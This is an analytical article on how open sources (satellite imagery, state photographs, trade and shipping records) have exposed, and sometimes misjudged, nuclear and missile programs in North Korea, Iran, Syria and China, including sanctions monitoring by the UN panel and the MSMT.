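Analysts knew about the centrifuge plant at Yongbyon because North Korea showed it to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, in November 2010. "Quite frankly, I was expecting not much," Hecker said the following year. He had imagined a couple of dozen centrifuges, but his hosts showed him a modern plant with about 2,000, on the site of an old fuel fabrication plant.

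The plant became public only after this visit, according to 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020). Yongbyon was the country's best-known nuclear site, and commercial satellites had been able to photograph it in detail for a decade. But the centrifuges were in a building that looked like part of an old complex, unlike the two enormous halls analysts had seen in an open pit at Natanz. Outside analysts had not announced an enrichment plant at Yongbyon based on satellite images.

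### Finding Kangson

The next plant became public through a leaked name. In May 2018 the Washington Post, citing David Albright, reported a secret enrichment site "believed to be called Kangsong." By the end of June the Post and NK Pro, the subscription service of NK News, had published the name American intelligence used, Kangson. Jeffrey Lewis and his team at the Middlebury Institute then looked for the building. That July, Ankit Panda, a journalist who worked with them, published an account in The Diplomat, *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018).

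Kangson was the colonial-era name of Chollima, a steel town just outside Pyongyang, and American intelligence often names North Korean sites after nearby towns. The team matched propaganda footage of Kim Jong Il and Kim Jong Un inspecting factories to the large buildings in the area, which left one that neither leader had visited in public. It stood behind a kilometer-long wall, next to apartment blocks of up to seven stories in a district of simple houses, and had a monument of the kind North Korea often erects after a leader's visit. In eight winter images from 2017 and 2018, snow covered the neighboring roofs but not this one.

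A US government source told Panda that the building was the one American intelligence called Kangson. Lewis was sure it was a sensitive defense site but said, "We can't say whether it is, or is not, an enrichment plant." Readers could check the wall and the roof for themselves, but they had to take the source's word for the most important link, that the building was Kangson, just as they had relied on confidential sources for the identification of Natanz. According to another of Panda's sources, American intelligence had noticed construction at the site in 2007 but took until 2010 to suspect a nuclear role.

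Within weeks, 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) expressed doubts, chiefly about the location. A December 2020 article from 38 North made a fuller case against Kangson being a uranium enrichment plant. Windows in a 2003 image suggested that the main building had an upper floor, and 38 North thought centrifuges on concrete pads of several hundred kilograms each would be too heavy for it. The site seemed to have neither air conditioning units like those at Yongbyon nor workshops for maintaining centrifuges. United Nations member states monitoring the site had seen no deliveries of uranium gas cylinders, although an enrichment plant of that size should need 40 to 60 a year. 38 North concluded that Kangson probably made centrifuge parts and that only an on-site inspection could establish its function.

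Albright told Reuters that "anomalies" kept him from high confidence that the site enriched uranium, according to Business Recorder's *Mysterious N.Korea site may be building nuclear components, report says*. A source familiar with American intelligence told Reuters there were reasons to believe it did, but no conclusive evidence.

North Korea largely ended the argument in September 2024, when its state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking among centrifuges at an unnamed plant. Analysts at Middlebury and NK Pro compared the photographs with satellite images and concluded that the plant was probably Kangson, as NK News reported in *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant*. By June 2025 Rafael Grossi of the IAEA was referring to "the Kangson enrichment plant." No inspector has been inside, but the case for enrichment is now strong, and the 2020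 article was almost certainly wrong about the building's main use. Most of its objections were based on the absence of features that analysts expected to see, which is weak evidence because North Korea may build its plants differently or hide the equipment indoors.

### Measuring from photographs

Lair and Lewis (2025), in *Suspect Enrichment Facility in the DPRK*, also used state photographs to estimate how many cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, each hall held. They assigned the September 2024 pictures to Kangson and a second set, from January 2025, to Yongbyon. Their figures imply 164 centrifuges per cascade.

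Lair and Lewis assumed that each centrifuge does about 4 separative work units a year. North Korean scientists have claimed this figure, and it is consistent with the Pakistani model that the country obtained in exchange for Nodong missiles and with customs data on parts it imported in the early 2000s. The last column of the table shows how much highly enriched uranium each hall could make if its centrifuges ran all year.

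| Hall | Completed | Cascades | Centrifuges | Kilograms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangson, main hall | 2003 | 24 | 3,936 | 73 |
| Yongbyon, first hall | 2010 | 12 | 1,968 | 37 |
| Yongbyon, second hall | 2013 | 16 | 2,624 | 49 |
| Yongbyon, annex | 2022 | 12 | 1,968 | 37 |
| Kangson, annex | 2024 | 12 | 1,968 | 37 |

Together these halls could make about 232 kilograms a year. The number of machines is more certain than the output of each machine, which photographs can't show. If each machine did 3 units instead of 4, the total would fall by a quarter.

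Analysts measure missiles in a similar way. Suppose a missile lies on a truck known to be 16 meters long. If the truck spans 800 pixels in a photograph and the missile 1,000, the missile is 20 meters long, provided both are about the same distance from the camera. The diameter is harder to measure. A missile 1.5 meters in diameter spans only 75 pixels at this scale, so a mistake of three pixels changes the estimated diameter by 4 percent and the estimated volume available for fuel by about 8 percent.

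Analysts can also calculate a missile's acceleration from a launch video. A missile that starts from rest and accelerates steadily at a rate *a* climbs its own length *L* in a time *t*, where *L* = ½*at*². If the 20-meter missile takes 3 seconds to clear its own length, it accelerates at about 4.4 meters per second squared. Its engine must also overcome gravity, which adds 9.8 meters per second squared, so the thrust is about 1.45 times the missile's weight. An analyst who can estimate the weight from the missile's size and fuel type can then calculate the thrust and estimate the range.

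Small errors change the result: if the time is 2.8 seconds instead of 3, the ratio rises from 1.45 to about 1.52. An editor who slows the film slightly will mislead anyone who doesn't notice. A missile also flies farther with a lighter load, and an empty nose cone looks the same as one with a warhead inside.

### One picture, two readings

Specialists agreed that North Korea was building an annex at Kangson but interpreted it differently. Early in 2024 North Korea put up a wall about 120 meters long, some 12 meters behind the main building. NK News, in *North Korea expanding suspected uranium enrichment site, satellite imagery shows*, suggested that the extension could hold more centrifuges and noted that Kim had called for more nuclear production the year before. Analysts at 38 North examined the floor plan before the annex had a roof. They saw partitions and, in *Construction at North Korea's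 Kangson Facility* (2024), judged that the spaces were suitable only for storage, workshops or offices.

The IAEA has since reported signs that enrichment began in the annex in January 2026. If the agency is right, 38 North drew the wrong conclusion despite its closer view of the building, and NK News did better by giving weight to Kim's stated goals.

Assessments of Yongbyon split in a similar way in September 2021. Between 25 August and 1 September, workers removed cooling units from a roof next to the centrifuge halls. 38 North thought the plant was unlikely to be running unless it had another way to cool it. On the same day, CNN reported signs that North Korea was expanding the plant, according to Asia Economy's *CNN "Signs of Expansion of Highly Enriched Uranium Production Facility"*. The two readings are compatible, since a plant may have to stop while builders enlarge it. The expansion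 did happen, and Lair and Lewis date the finished annex to 2022.

### New halls in 2025 and 2026

In mid-December 2024, workers near the Radiochemical Laboratory at Yongbyon dug rows of large square holes like those used for the footings of large buildings. Within four months they had put up a two-story steel frame with a large central hall, and by June 2025 the outside was nearly finished. Beyond Parallel, the North Korea project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the construction in *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026). It measured the building at about 120 by 48 meters, compared with 115 by 52 for the main building at Kangson.

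Grossi drew attention to the likeness on 9 June 2025 but released no pictures. The next day Lair and Lewis published the coordinates of a building they had already been watching that matched his description. They noted that its central hall was about 95 meters long, while the first halls at Yongbyon and the original halls at Kahuta, the Pakistani plant whose director had helped North Korea, were 93 meters. They estimated that it could hold 24, 28 or 32 cascades, depending on how tightly North Korea packed them.

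By April 2026 the building had cooling units, a probable standby generator and a power line, but Beyond Parallel still did not call it an enrichment plant. It cited Kumchang-ri, a suspected nuclear site that outsiders inspected in 1999, as a reason for caution until independent inspectors had been inside the new building. It also noted that the new compound lacked the monuments that had helped draw attention to Kangson.

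On 3 June 2026 state media published photographs of Kim at a newly opened plant for making nuclear material, again without saying where it was. Five days later Grossi told the IAEA's board that the interior was consistent with the new building at Yongbyon, as Davenport (2026) reports in *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*. In a report dated 28 August, the agency compared the photographs with satellite images from the construction period and identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant. The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) gives the agency's estimate of up to 28 cascades.

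That was the middle figure Lair and Lewis had given a year earlier, but the match was partly luck, because they had worked from the floor area of a single story and the photographs indicate cascades on two. The photographs also weaken one of the 2020 objections to Kangson, since North Korea evidently does install centrifuges on upper floors.

The count allows a rough test of Kim's claim in June that capacity for making weapons-grade material had "more than doubled" in five years. On Lair and Lewis's figures, North Korea had 52 cascades before 2022. The two annexes added 24, and the new building adds 28 if it is full, for a total of 104. That is exactly double, and capacity could have grown by more than that if the new machines are more sophisticated, as state media said. The test is not fully independent, because the analysts' counts come largely from photographs that the government chose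 to publish, though it did not announce how many machines they showed or where the halls were.

Estimates of the uranium itself differ more. VERTIC, a British verification nonprofit, estimated the country's total capacity at about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). VERTIC attributed 160 kilograms of that to the new building. Lair and Lewis estimated 85 kilograms for 28 cascades, which would make the national total about 317. The difference of nearly 60 kilograms is enough for more than two bombs by the IAEA's working figure. VERTIC's estimate for the new hall implies either more machines or better ones, and outsiders cannot yet tell which.

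North Korea soon began extending its original plant at Yongbyon as well. *North Korea expanding uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon* (Zwirko, 2026) reported the extension on 29 September, using Planet Labs images that showed work starting in the middle of that month. The IAEA announced it seven weeks later, on 18 November, and said the exterior had been complete since late October.

John Ford, Sam Lair and Jeffrey Lewis described a small, L-shaped addition whose purpose the images did not reveal. They thought it probably held centrifuges, like the Kangson annex, but its awkward position meant it could instead have an operational or administrative role (Lair, 2026, in *Keeping up with the Kangs*). If it holds centrifuges at the density of the Kangson annex, Lair estimates that they would produce another 37 kilograms of enriched uranium a year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North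 Korea's Yongbyon expansion raises uranium output concerns*. The Institute for Science and International Security saw one large hall without internal walls. It suggested that North Korea might have designed the hall to make weapon-grade uranium, but also listed reactor-grade enrichment, support for the existing halls, and research as possibilities (The Korea Times, 2026, in *N. Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex expansion may boost weapons-grade uranium production*). An open floor does not prove that the building holds centrifuges, but given the Kangson annex, it is stronger evidence for them than partitions would be against them.

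These doubts are narrower than those about Iran. North Korea announces that it makes weapons-grade material, so nobody has to argue about whether its program is civilian. Analysts add the location, dates and approximate scale, but only for places where they know to look. Panda reported in 2018 that American military intelligence had detected a third covert enrichment site, and in March 2026 Chung, the South Korean minister, named the town of Kusong. Press accounts of Grossi's statements that autumn mention enrichment only at Kangson and Yongbyon. On 3 December 2026, Zwirko's *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex* reported work on a large new facility beside the main reactor.

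## What did trade and shipping records add?

Few states can make everything a weapons program needs, and their foreign suppliers of steel, chemicals, pumps and electronics keep records. These records can identify who sold the machines inside a hall, which satellite pictures of its construction can't show. Lair and Lewis's estimate of North Korea's centrifuge output relied partly on customs data about imported parts.

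### What the paperwork contains

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Customs statistics | How much of a broad class of goods one country bought from another | The buyer and the exact item |
| Company registries | Directors, shareholders and addresses that several firms share | The real owner behind a hired director |
| Bills of lading, the carrier's receipts for cargo | The sender, the receiver, the ports and a description of the goods | Whether the description is true, and who finally uses the goods |
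| Ship-position signals | Routes, port calls and stops at sea | The cargo, and the route itself if the crew falsifies the signal |
| Leaked orders and payments | The exact item, the quantity and who paid | Whether the goods arrived and what the buyer did with them |

Customs statistics are the easiest of these records to obtain, but they are hard to use for tracking dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Nearly all countries sort traded goods by the same six-digit codes. Code 8401.20 covers machinery for separating isotopes, but smugglers are unlikely to declare it. Centrifuges also need frequency converters to control the speed of their motors, and these share code 8504.40 with phone chargers and laptop power supplies. AI chips likewise share codes with other processors.

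If a country imports $200 million of goods a year under the converter code, a secret plant's $2 million order for 1,000 converters would be 1 percent of the total, and ordinary changes in demand could easily hide it. Trade statistics are more useful when a country has little civilian need for a product, or when its figures don't match its supplier's. North Korea publishes no trade statistics, so analysts have to use what its partners report.

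Ships are easier to track than individual crates. Large ships on international voyages must carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a transmitter that broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed to prevent collisions. Receivers on shore and on satellites pick up the signals, and companies sell the tracking data. Each ship also has a seven-digit International Maritime Organization number that stays the same when its name, flag or owner changes.

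The last digit of a ship's seven-digit IMO number is a check on the others. It must match the last digit of the sum you get by multiplying the first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 respectively and adding the results. For the Iranian container ship Barzin, number 9820269, the sum is 63 + 48 + 10 + 0 + 6 + 12 = 139, which ends in 9. This check catches about nine in ten numbers made up at random, but it can't catch a ship that uses another ship's genuine number.

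### Orders in a university's name

Iran's Physics Research Center was a military-linked institute in Tehran. In the late 1980s and early 1990s it tried to buy equipment abroad by telex, a system of typed messages between numbered machines. The Institute for Science and International Security obtained about 1,600 of these telexes and published its first report on them on 23 February 2012, according to the list in its *PHRC Reports*. The telexes were private messages, but the Institute put the ones it discussed on its website, which made them open sources and let others check its reading.

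Many of the orders carried the name of Sharif University of Technology, which gave suppliers an innocent reason to sell. Albright and Brannan, in *The Physics Research Center Telexes*, found that the university's purchasing department sent the first inquiries, but the center and its head appeared as the responsible party once payment was due. When one European supplier had trouble collecting its money, the bank's Frankfurt branch sent its questions to the center's telex number, not the university's.

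The numbers on some telexes also pointed to the center. In 1990 the university's telex machine sent inquiries about whole body counters, which measure radioactivity inside a person, and about an instrument for analyzing radiation. The messages were numbered 1149.606 and 1215.637, a format the center used, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *The Telexes* attributes them to the center's Department 6, which handled radiation safety. Iran had also told the supplier of some American-made equipment that it was for the university, but in 2004 the equipment was traced to the center's headquarters.

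The telexes contradicted Iran's statement to the IAEA that the center had not used the university as a front. Trade records can help safeguards inspectors in this way, by letting them compare a state's declaration with what its suppliers and banks were told. Iran acknowledged that the center had done nuclear-related research but said the work was meant to prepare the country for a nuclear strike, according to an Associated Press report carried by Israel National News.

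The whole body counters fit Iran's explanation well, since a country preparing for a nuclear strike would want to measure contamination in survivors. Orders for centrifuge equipment and uranium conversion don't fit it. In 1992 someone using the university's name repeatedly asked a British company about 45 canisters of fluorine, about 100 kilograms in all, according to a newspaper story reposted on Little Green Footballs as *Formerly Secret Telexes Offer Window Into Iran's Nuclear Deceit*. Fluorine is used to make the uranium gas that centrifuges spin. Chemically, 100 kilograms could complete the conversion of at most about 630 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains less than 5 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for research but not for a bomb.

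Albright and Brannan concluded that the center had managed a secret military nuclear program whose long-term aim was to prepare for nuclear weapons. ZNetwork's *Misreading Iran's Intentions* objects that all the orders that interested intelligence agencies were for dual-use goods. According to ZNetwork, the agencies became suspicious because of the center's telex number, since they knew that the center had contracts with the Iranian military. The objection is partly fair, because an order doesn't prove how the buyer used the goods or even that they arrived. But a buyer with an innocent purpose has less reason to hide behind a university, so the deception is better established than the weapons aim.

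Publicity also led Iran to hide its purchases better. After foreign media reported in 1993 that the university was buying for a secret centrifuge program, the center used the university's name less often.

### Missile chemicals from China

Most of Iran's solid-fueled ballistic missiles burn a propellant that is about 70 percent ammonium perchlorate, which manufacturers make from sodium perchlorate. In January 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that two Iranian ships would carry sodium perchlorate from China to Iran. According to Marine Link's account of the report, the Golbon would carry 34 containers and the Jairan would follow with 22, enough in total for 260 midrange missiles. CNN's *Ship carrying missile fuel supplies for Iran arrives from China* (Vandoorne, Mezzofiore and colleagues, 2025) put the shipment at 1,000 tons and named the buyer as the procurement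 department of the Self Sufficiency Jihad Organization.

The missile figure is at least consistent with the tonnage. A thousand tons of sodium perchlorate can yield at most about 960 tons of ammonium perchlorate, because ammonium is lighter than the sodium it replaces. If ammonium perchlorate makes up 70 percent of the propellant, that is enough for about 1,370 tons of propellant, or 5.3 tons for each of 260 missiles.

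Ship-tracking data let outsiders follow the voyages. The officials had expected both ships to sail without stopping at any port. But the Golbon spent two days at Gaolan, a port in the southern Chinese city of Zhuhai, before reaching Bandar Abbas in Iran on 13 February, according to USAGM's *Second Iranian ship suspected of carrying missile ingredient leaves China*. On 29 March observers spotted a ship at anchor off Bandar Abbas that matched the Jairan in its 127-meter length and deck cranes. It was probably waiting to unload, according to The Maritime Executive's *Shipload of Rocket Fuel Arrives in Iran* (2025).

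The ship tracking does not show what was in the containers. The claim about the cargo came from the officials, and the tracking confirmed only that the ships went roughly where the officials had said they would. That raises confidence in the officials somewhat, but someone who distrusts them can accept every position report and still doubt their claim about the cargo. The number of containers is also uncertain. The Financial Times figures add up to 56, while The Maritime Executive's *Iran Steps Up Imports of Chinese Rocket Fuel Material* (2025) gives 58.

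Later in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that more of the chemical was on its way to Iran. Three container ships owned by Iran's state shipping line, including the Barzin, were then anchored off Shanghai. The Maritime Executive's *More Iranian Ships Inbound with Ballistic Missile Propellant* named them but said that only their owner, location and the type of cargo they could carry linked them to the report. It also said that Iranian authorities had still not convincingly explained a large explosion at the Bandar Abbas container port on 26 April, which some reports blamed on sodium perchlorate from the Golbon and the Jairan.

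The trade then grew. CNN, citing European intelligence, reported at least ten shipments totaling about 2,000 tons, which began arriving on 29 September 2025, after Iran's European critics had triggered the return of UN sanctions. In June, Israel had struck the plants at Parchin and Shahrud that mix such propellant. *Sanctions Gray Area Helping Iran To Replenish Missile Stockpile* describes the trade as a sanctions gray area, so even people who agreed on what was shipped might still disagree about whether anyone had broken a rule.

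In March 2026 the Washington Post used ship-tracking data, satellite images and sanctions records to report that the Barzin and another Iranian ship, the Shabdis, had left Gaolan with cargo for Iran. Experts said the port handles large volumes of industrial chemicals, including sodium perchlorate, according to Iran International. The ships' departure from Gaolan therefore fits the suspicion that they carried sodium perchlorate, but the port ships many other chemicals too. China's past supply makes the suspicion more reasonable. Jeffrey Lewis has said that China has been a primary source of the chemical for Iran's missiles since at least the mid-2000s, according to gCaptain, a shipping news site.

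### Oil and coal at sea

UN sanctions limit how much refined oil North Korea may import and ban its coal exports. North Korea can get around the oil limit through ship-to-ship transfers, in which one tanker pumps oil to another at sea so that the foreign ship never enters a North Korean port. The crew may turn off the AIS transmitter beforehand, which leaves a gap in the ship's track that analysts can notice but can't fill without an image.

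Some operators go further and give a ship a false identity. *Unmasked* (2021), by the Washington research nonprofit C4ADS, examined the practice. One case was the tanker Subblic, which had sent no AIS signal since 2018. UN observers knew it had delivered oil to North Korea at least 17 times in 2019 and 2020. According to Global Trade Review's *Vessel identity laundering*, the Subblic took over the clean registration of another vessel, the Hai Zhou, which had itself moved to a newly created identity. Anyone looking up the Subblic's new identity would have found the papers of a ship with no record of those deliveries. Satellite images, which record the hull rather than the registration, showed the Subblic still delivering oil in June 2021.

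Company records connect the ships to people ashore. The UN's experts found that a Taiwanese consultancy had helped a company registered in the Seychelles apply for a ship number for the tanker Yuk Tung. They could not identify who then fraudulently applied for registration papers from Equatorial Guinea. Records can span three or four jurisdictions without revealing the applicant's name. Sayari's *Understanding DPRK Ship-to-Ship Transfers Using Public Records* retraces the case, though Sayari sells access to such records and has an interest in showing their value.

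More recent work compares ships' signals with images. In May 2025 James Byrne, founder of the nonprofit Open Source Centre, showed the Security Council images of six ships, including the Armani, the Cartier and the Casio, loading North Korean coal. Their transmitters gave positions in other countries, according to the United Nations' *Persistent Pursuit of Nuclear Weapons by Pyongyang Continues to Undermine Global Non-proliferation*. A false signal is better evidence than a missing one. A transmitter can fail by accident, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a ship loading coal in North Korea to transmit a position elsewhere.

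Tracking a single ship is easier than counting all the traffic. The Conversation's *We tracked a North Korean dark ship* puts the fleet at up to 750 vessels and says that nobody will ever know the exact number. Lloyd's List's *North Korea's sanctioned fleet more active after UN watchdog goes dark* reports that foreign port calls by sanctioned ships linked to North Korea rose from 4 in 2019 to 25 in 2025, and that suspected ship-to-ship transfers reached 91, the most in 11 years. The researchers it cites blame the end of UN monitoring. That may be part of the reason, but the port-call comparison starts five years before the monitoring ended, and better satellites would also increase the number of transfers detected.

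The groups doing this work overlap a good deal. *The Sailors of Panama* (2019), from the London research institute RUSI, used company records to trace a firm that had already appeared in a UN report in 2013. C4ADS's *In China's Shadow* (2016), on the overseas companies that finance and supply North Korea's weapons programs, thanks a C4ADS fellow who had been one of the UN's experts. Byrne was at RUSI when he wrote *Black Gold* (Byrne, Byrne and colleagues, 2021) with C4ADS analysts. RAND's *North Korea's Black Knights and Dark Networks* drew its map of the evasion network partly from UN material. It also found that governments had apparently not sanctioned many of the network's most important companies and people. Because of this overlap, several reports naming the same company may trace back to one discovery.

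### The panel with rivals on it

In 2009 the UN Security Council set up a panel of experts to help its North Korea sanctions committee. The panel had eight members, including nationals of the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China, and usually reported twice a year. It collected evidence from governments, shipping records and satellite images. Because a Russian and a Chinese expert sat on the panel, its findings were harder to dismiss as one side's accusations.

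China still objected when the findings embarrassed it. After someone leaked the panel's 2019 report to the press, China's UN mission complained of "baseless accusations against China" and asked for an investigation of the leak, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese UN mission angry at leakage of DPRK report* (2020). In 2023, after a letter to China cited tankers that the panel had observed, a Chinese spokeswoman replied that her country had "always earnestly fulfilled its international obligations," according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China says strictly implements UN resolutions amid North Korea oil tanker row* (2023). The article does not report that she disputed the tankers' movements.

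The Council had renewed the panel's mandate unanimously for 14 years. On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed another one-year extension, while 13 members voted for it and China abstained. The mandate expired on 30 April, according to the *May 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024) from Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council.

Russia's ambassador attacked the sanctions and said that the panel had become a weapon of the West and spent its time "analysing newspaper headlines and assessing poor-quality photos," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The American representative said Russia cast the veto because the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations over the previous year. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. The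 timing supports the American explanation, although Russia had also demanded that the whole sanctions regime expire after a year unless the Council renewed it. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman defended China's abstention, saying that "blindly imposing sanctions cannot solve the issue," in Zawya's *China opposes blindly sanctioning N. Korea after UN Security Council vote*.

### The team without them

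In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the work. The team is not a UN body, so Russia can't veto it. Its findings come only from the United States and its partners, since neither Russia nor China is a member. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says that some Council members seem to regard the team as less authoritative than a body the Council had created. The forecast suggests that the team could gain credibility by admitting more countries and explaining more about how it works.

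The team has published three reports. The first, dated 29 May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, including arms transfers. The second, from October 2025, covered North Korea's hacking and IT workers. It estimated that North Korea had stolen at least $1.65 billion between January and September 2025, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*.

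The third, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), came out on 16 September 2026. It estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work in at least 17 countries, nearly all of them in China and Russia, and that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The Security Council had required every country to send such workers home by 2019. The estimate of the number of workers is imprecise, with an upper figure nearly three times the lower one. The report gives an average wage of $7,500 a year in Russia. At that wage, 35,600 workers would earn about $267 million, so the lower revenue figure probably relies on earnings from better-paid workers, such as IT specialists.

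The report relies on information from member governments as well as open sources, so outsiders can check only part of it. The team notified 35 countries before publication and included replies that added new information. This gave the accused a chance to correct mistakes, but much less influence than helping to write the report would have.

North Korea called the third report illegal. Its foreign ministry said that the team "distorts normal as abnormal" and that the country's exchanges with others were legitimate rights under treaties, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026). The ministry defended the labor program and did not deny that it existed, so the dispute is mostly about whether the program violates sanctions.

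Russia has mainly attacked the team's right to exist. Maria Zakharova, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, called the team "illegal" and its members "uninvited enthusiasts bypassing the UN Security Council," according to *North Korea slams Western report*. Byrne presented new evidence of sanctions violations at a Council meeting in April 2026. Russia's ambassador called the meeting an abuse of the Council's resolutions and asked for sanctions to be eased, Financial News (2026) reported. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, called the team counterproductive and urged a return to dialogue. None of these replies addressed a particular ship, company or payment.

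When the team's members published their third report, they asked the Council to restore the panel with its old strength and structure, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*. Meanwhile, they act on the findings themselves. In late October 2026, the 11 countries and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and European sanctions against North Korea's sources of funding, as The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US, partners reaffirm N. Korea denuclearization goal, back sanctions enforcement* (2026) reported.

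According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, they also wrote to the Council's president in September to ask that the sanctions committee, on which Russia and China still sit, review the evidence in the third report. The committee had no chair when the Council met on 25 November to discuss the committee's work, because members had failed all year to agree on who should lead such bodies.

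## When was public evidence wrong, faked or withheld?

Russia had its own reasons for mocking the UN panel's photographs, but independent analysts have sometimes published false findings about weapons programs. Propagandists have also spread forged satellite images, and companies have withheld real ones from their customers.

### A spinning mill in Syria

On 1 November 2011 the Associated Press (2011) reported that UN investigators had identified a suspicious complex in the Syrian city of Al-Hasakah, whose buildings closely matched the design of an enrichment plant that A. Q. Khan, the father of Pakistan's atomic bomb, had provided to Libya. The AP's sources were a senior diplomat and a former UN investigator. It also reported that the complex now seemed to be a cotton-spinning plant and that investigators had found no sign of nuclear work there, but it called the match in design an unlikely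 coincidence. Israel had bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, so a second secret project was easy to believe.

The suspicion was already several years old. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) traced it partly to a 2006 Kuwaiti news report, never confirmed, that claimed to draw on European intelligence. From 2009, IAEA experts thought aerial photographs of the factory resembled plans for a centrifuge plant.

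Jeffrey Lewis heard that reporters were asking about the site and tried to identify it before the story ran. In *Hasaka Spinning Factory*, posted on Arms Control Wonk on 24 October 2011, he concluded from photographs that it was most likely a textile mill of that name. A reader of the blog suggested that Germans could check, since the mill was supposed to have used East German machines. Paul-Anton Krüger, a reporter at the Süddeutsche Zeitung, followed up. He found manufacturers' logos in pictures on the mill's website and telephoned companies until he reached Jürgen Grobe, the project's chief engineer, who said he had built the mill.

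Grobe had supervised the work from spring 1981 until April 1984, and he described the layout before Krüger sent him the satellite image. Lewis then found the mill in a Landsat image from May 1984, which confirmed the date without relying on Grobe's memory. Khan made his first documented approach to a foreign customer in January 1984, well over two years after construction began. Lewis and Krüger published this evidence against the claim in Arms Control Wonk's *Closing The File On Hasaka* on 4 November 2011, three days after the Associated Press published the claim. It had circulated among officials for at least two years.

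The mistake was to treat a resemblance as strong evidence without asking how many ordinary buildings would also resemble the plans. Suppose a country has 1,000 large industrial buildings and one in 500 happens to look like the Libyan design, which makes two chance matches. Even if the country certainly had one secret plant built to the same design, an analyst who came across a match would have only a one-in-three chance of having found the plant. If there were only a 10 percent chance that such a plant existed, the chance that the match was the plant would fall below 5 percent.

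The claim had some influence while people believed it. The Washington Institute urged the American government to use it to press Syria for full inspections and Pakistan for access to Khan. Lewis worried more about the period before publication, because three knowledgeable people told him afterward that they had already known about the site. If Syria had admitted to its reactor, he argued, officials who had heard the rumor would have suspected it of hiding a better route to the bomb. He compared this to a false alarm in 2005 about a North Korean nuclear test, when officials passed around a rumor of a reviewing stand that did not exist. The rumor never appeared in a formal briefing, so nobody had to defend it.

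Corrections need checking too. In a later account of the case, Lewis misdates the Associated Press story to 2009. He also says East Germany built the mill in the early 1990s, then gives the date as the early 1980s in the next sentence.

### A film set and a fertilizer plant

Another misreading came from the Institute for Science and International Security, which had published the first picture of Natanz. In June 2021 Fox News reported suspicious activity, including possible camouflage, beside Sanjarian, a site near Tehran where the Institute says Iran once worked on nuclear weapons. A company called The Intel Lab had produced the analysis with support from one of the Institute's main consultants. An Iranian official at the United Nations replied within days that the images showed the set of a television series.

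The official was right. In *Just What is Going on at Sanjarian?* (Albright and Burkhard 2021), the Institute accepted that the covering and the cars belonged to the film crew, and admitted that it "did not vet this report as well as we should have." The set was 100 meters from the site, across a dry riverbed. Albright and Burkhard said that the analysts' motives were sound and that Sanjarian still deserved an inspection. Both may be true, but the analysts had still misread the image, and Iran was able to correct its accusers in public.

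The analysts who studied Iraq before the 2003 war were more careful. No UN inspector had worked there since December 1998, and in August 2002 the Bush administration was considering how to remove Saddam Hussein. Bender (2002), in *Commercial Satellites Track Suspected WMD Facilities*, reported that outside analysts had found signs of rebuilding at sites that bombs or inspectors had disabled. Corey Hinderstein, who helped identify Natanz four months later, said that the phosphate plant at Al-Qaim appeared to be running again. A former enrichment plant at Tarmiya still had collapsed roofs.

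A phosphate plant can make fertilizer, insecticide or ingredients for nerve gas. Both analysts and officials said the images couldn't show which one a plant was making, or help find sites nobody had suspected. "You're not looking for biohazard signs on the roof," said John Pike, who had examined the Nodong missile range two years earlier. After the invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The images had correctly shown the construction, but people who took them as proof of weapons were inferring something the images didn't show.

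Private analysts' choice of sites was also less independent than it looked. The Pentagon's mapping agency was buying many commercial images of Iraq, and most went into the companies' archives, where others could buy them cheaply. The analysts therefore had the best coverage of places the American government already wanted to see.

### Three thousand warheads

In 2011 a Georgetown University study of China's military tunnels suggested that China might have up to 3,000 nuclear weapons. Kristensen (2011), in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, checked the claim against the amount of bomb material China could have made. That many thermonuclear warheads would need 9 to 12 tons of plutonium and 45 to 75 tons of highly enriched uranium. China had about 16 tons of the uranium and about 1.8 tons of plutonium left from its weapons production, enough plutonium for 450 to 600 warheads. States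 also keep some material in reserve, and each warhead needs a missile or aircraft to carry it. Kristensen put the arsenal at about 240 warheads.

Kristensen's figures for the material were estimates too, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of five or more to allow for 3,000 warheads. He also checked a satellite image that the study said showed a base for DF-31 long-range missiles in a valley near Kunming, by laying a picture of the missile's launch vehicle over it at the same scale. The roads and tunnel entrances were too narrow for the vehicle, and the buildings looked more like an ammunition depot.

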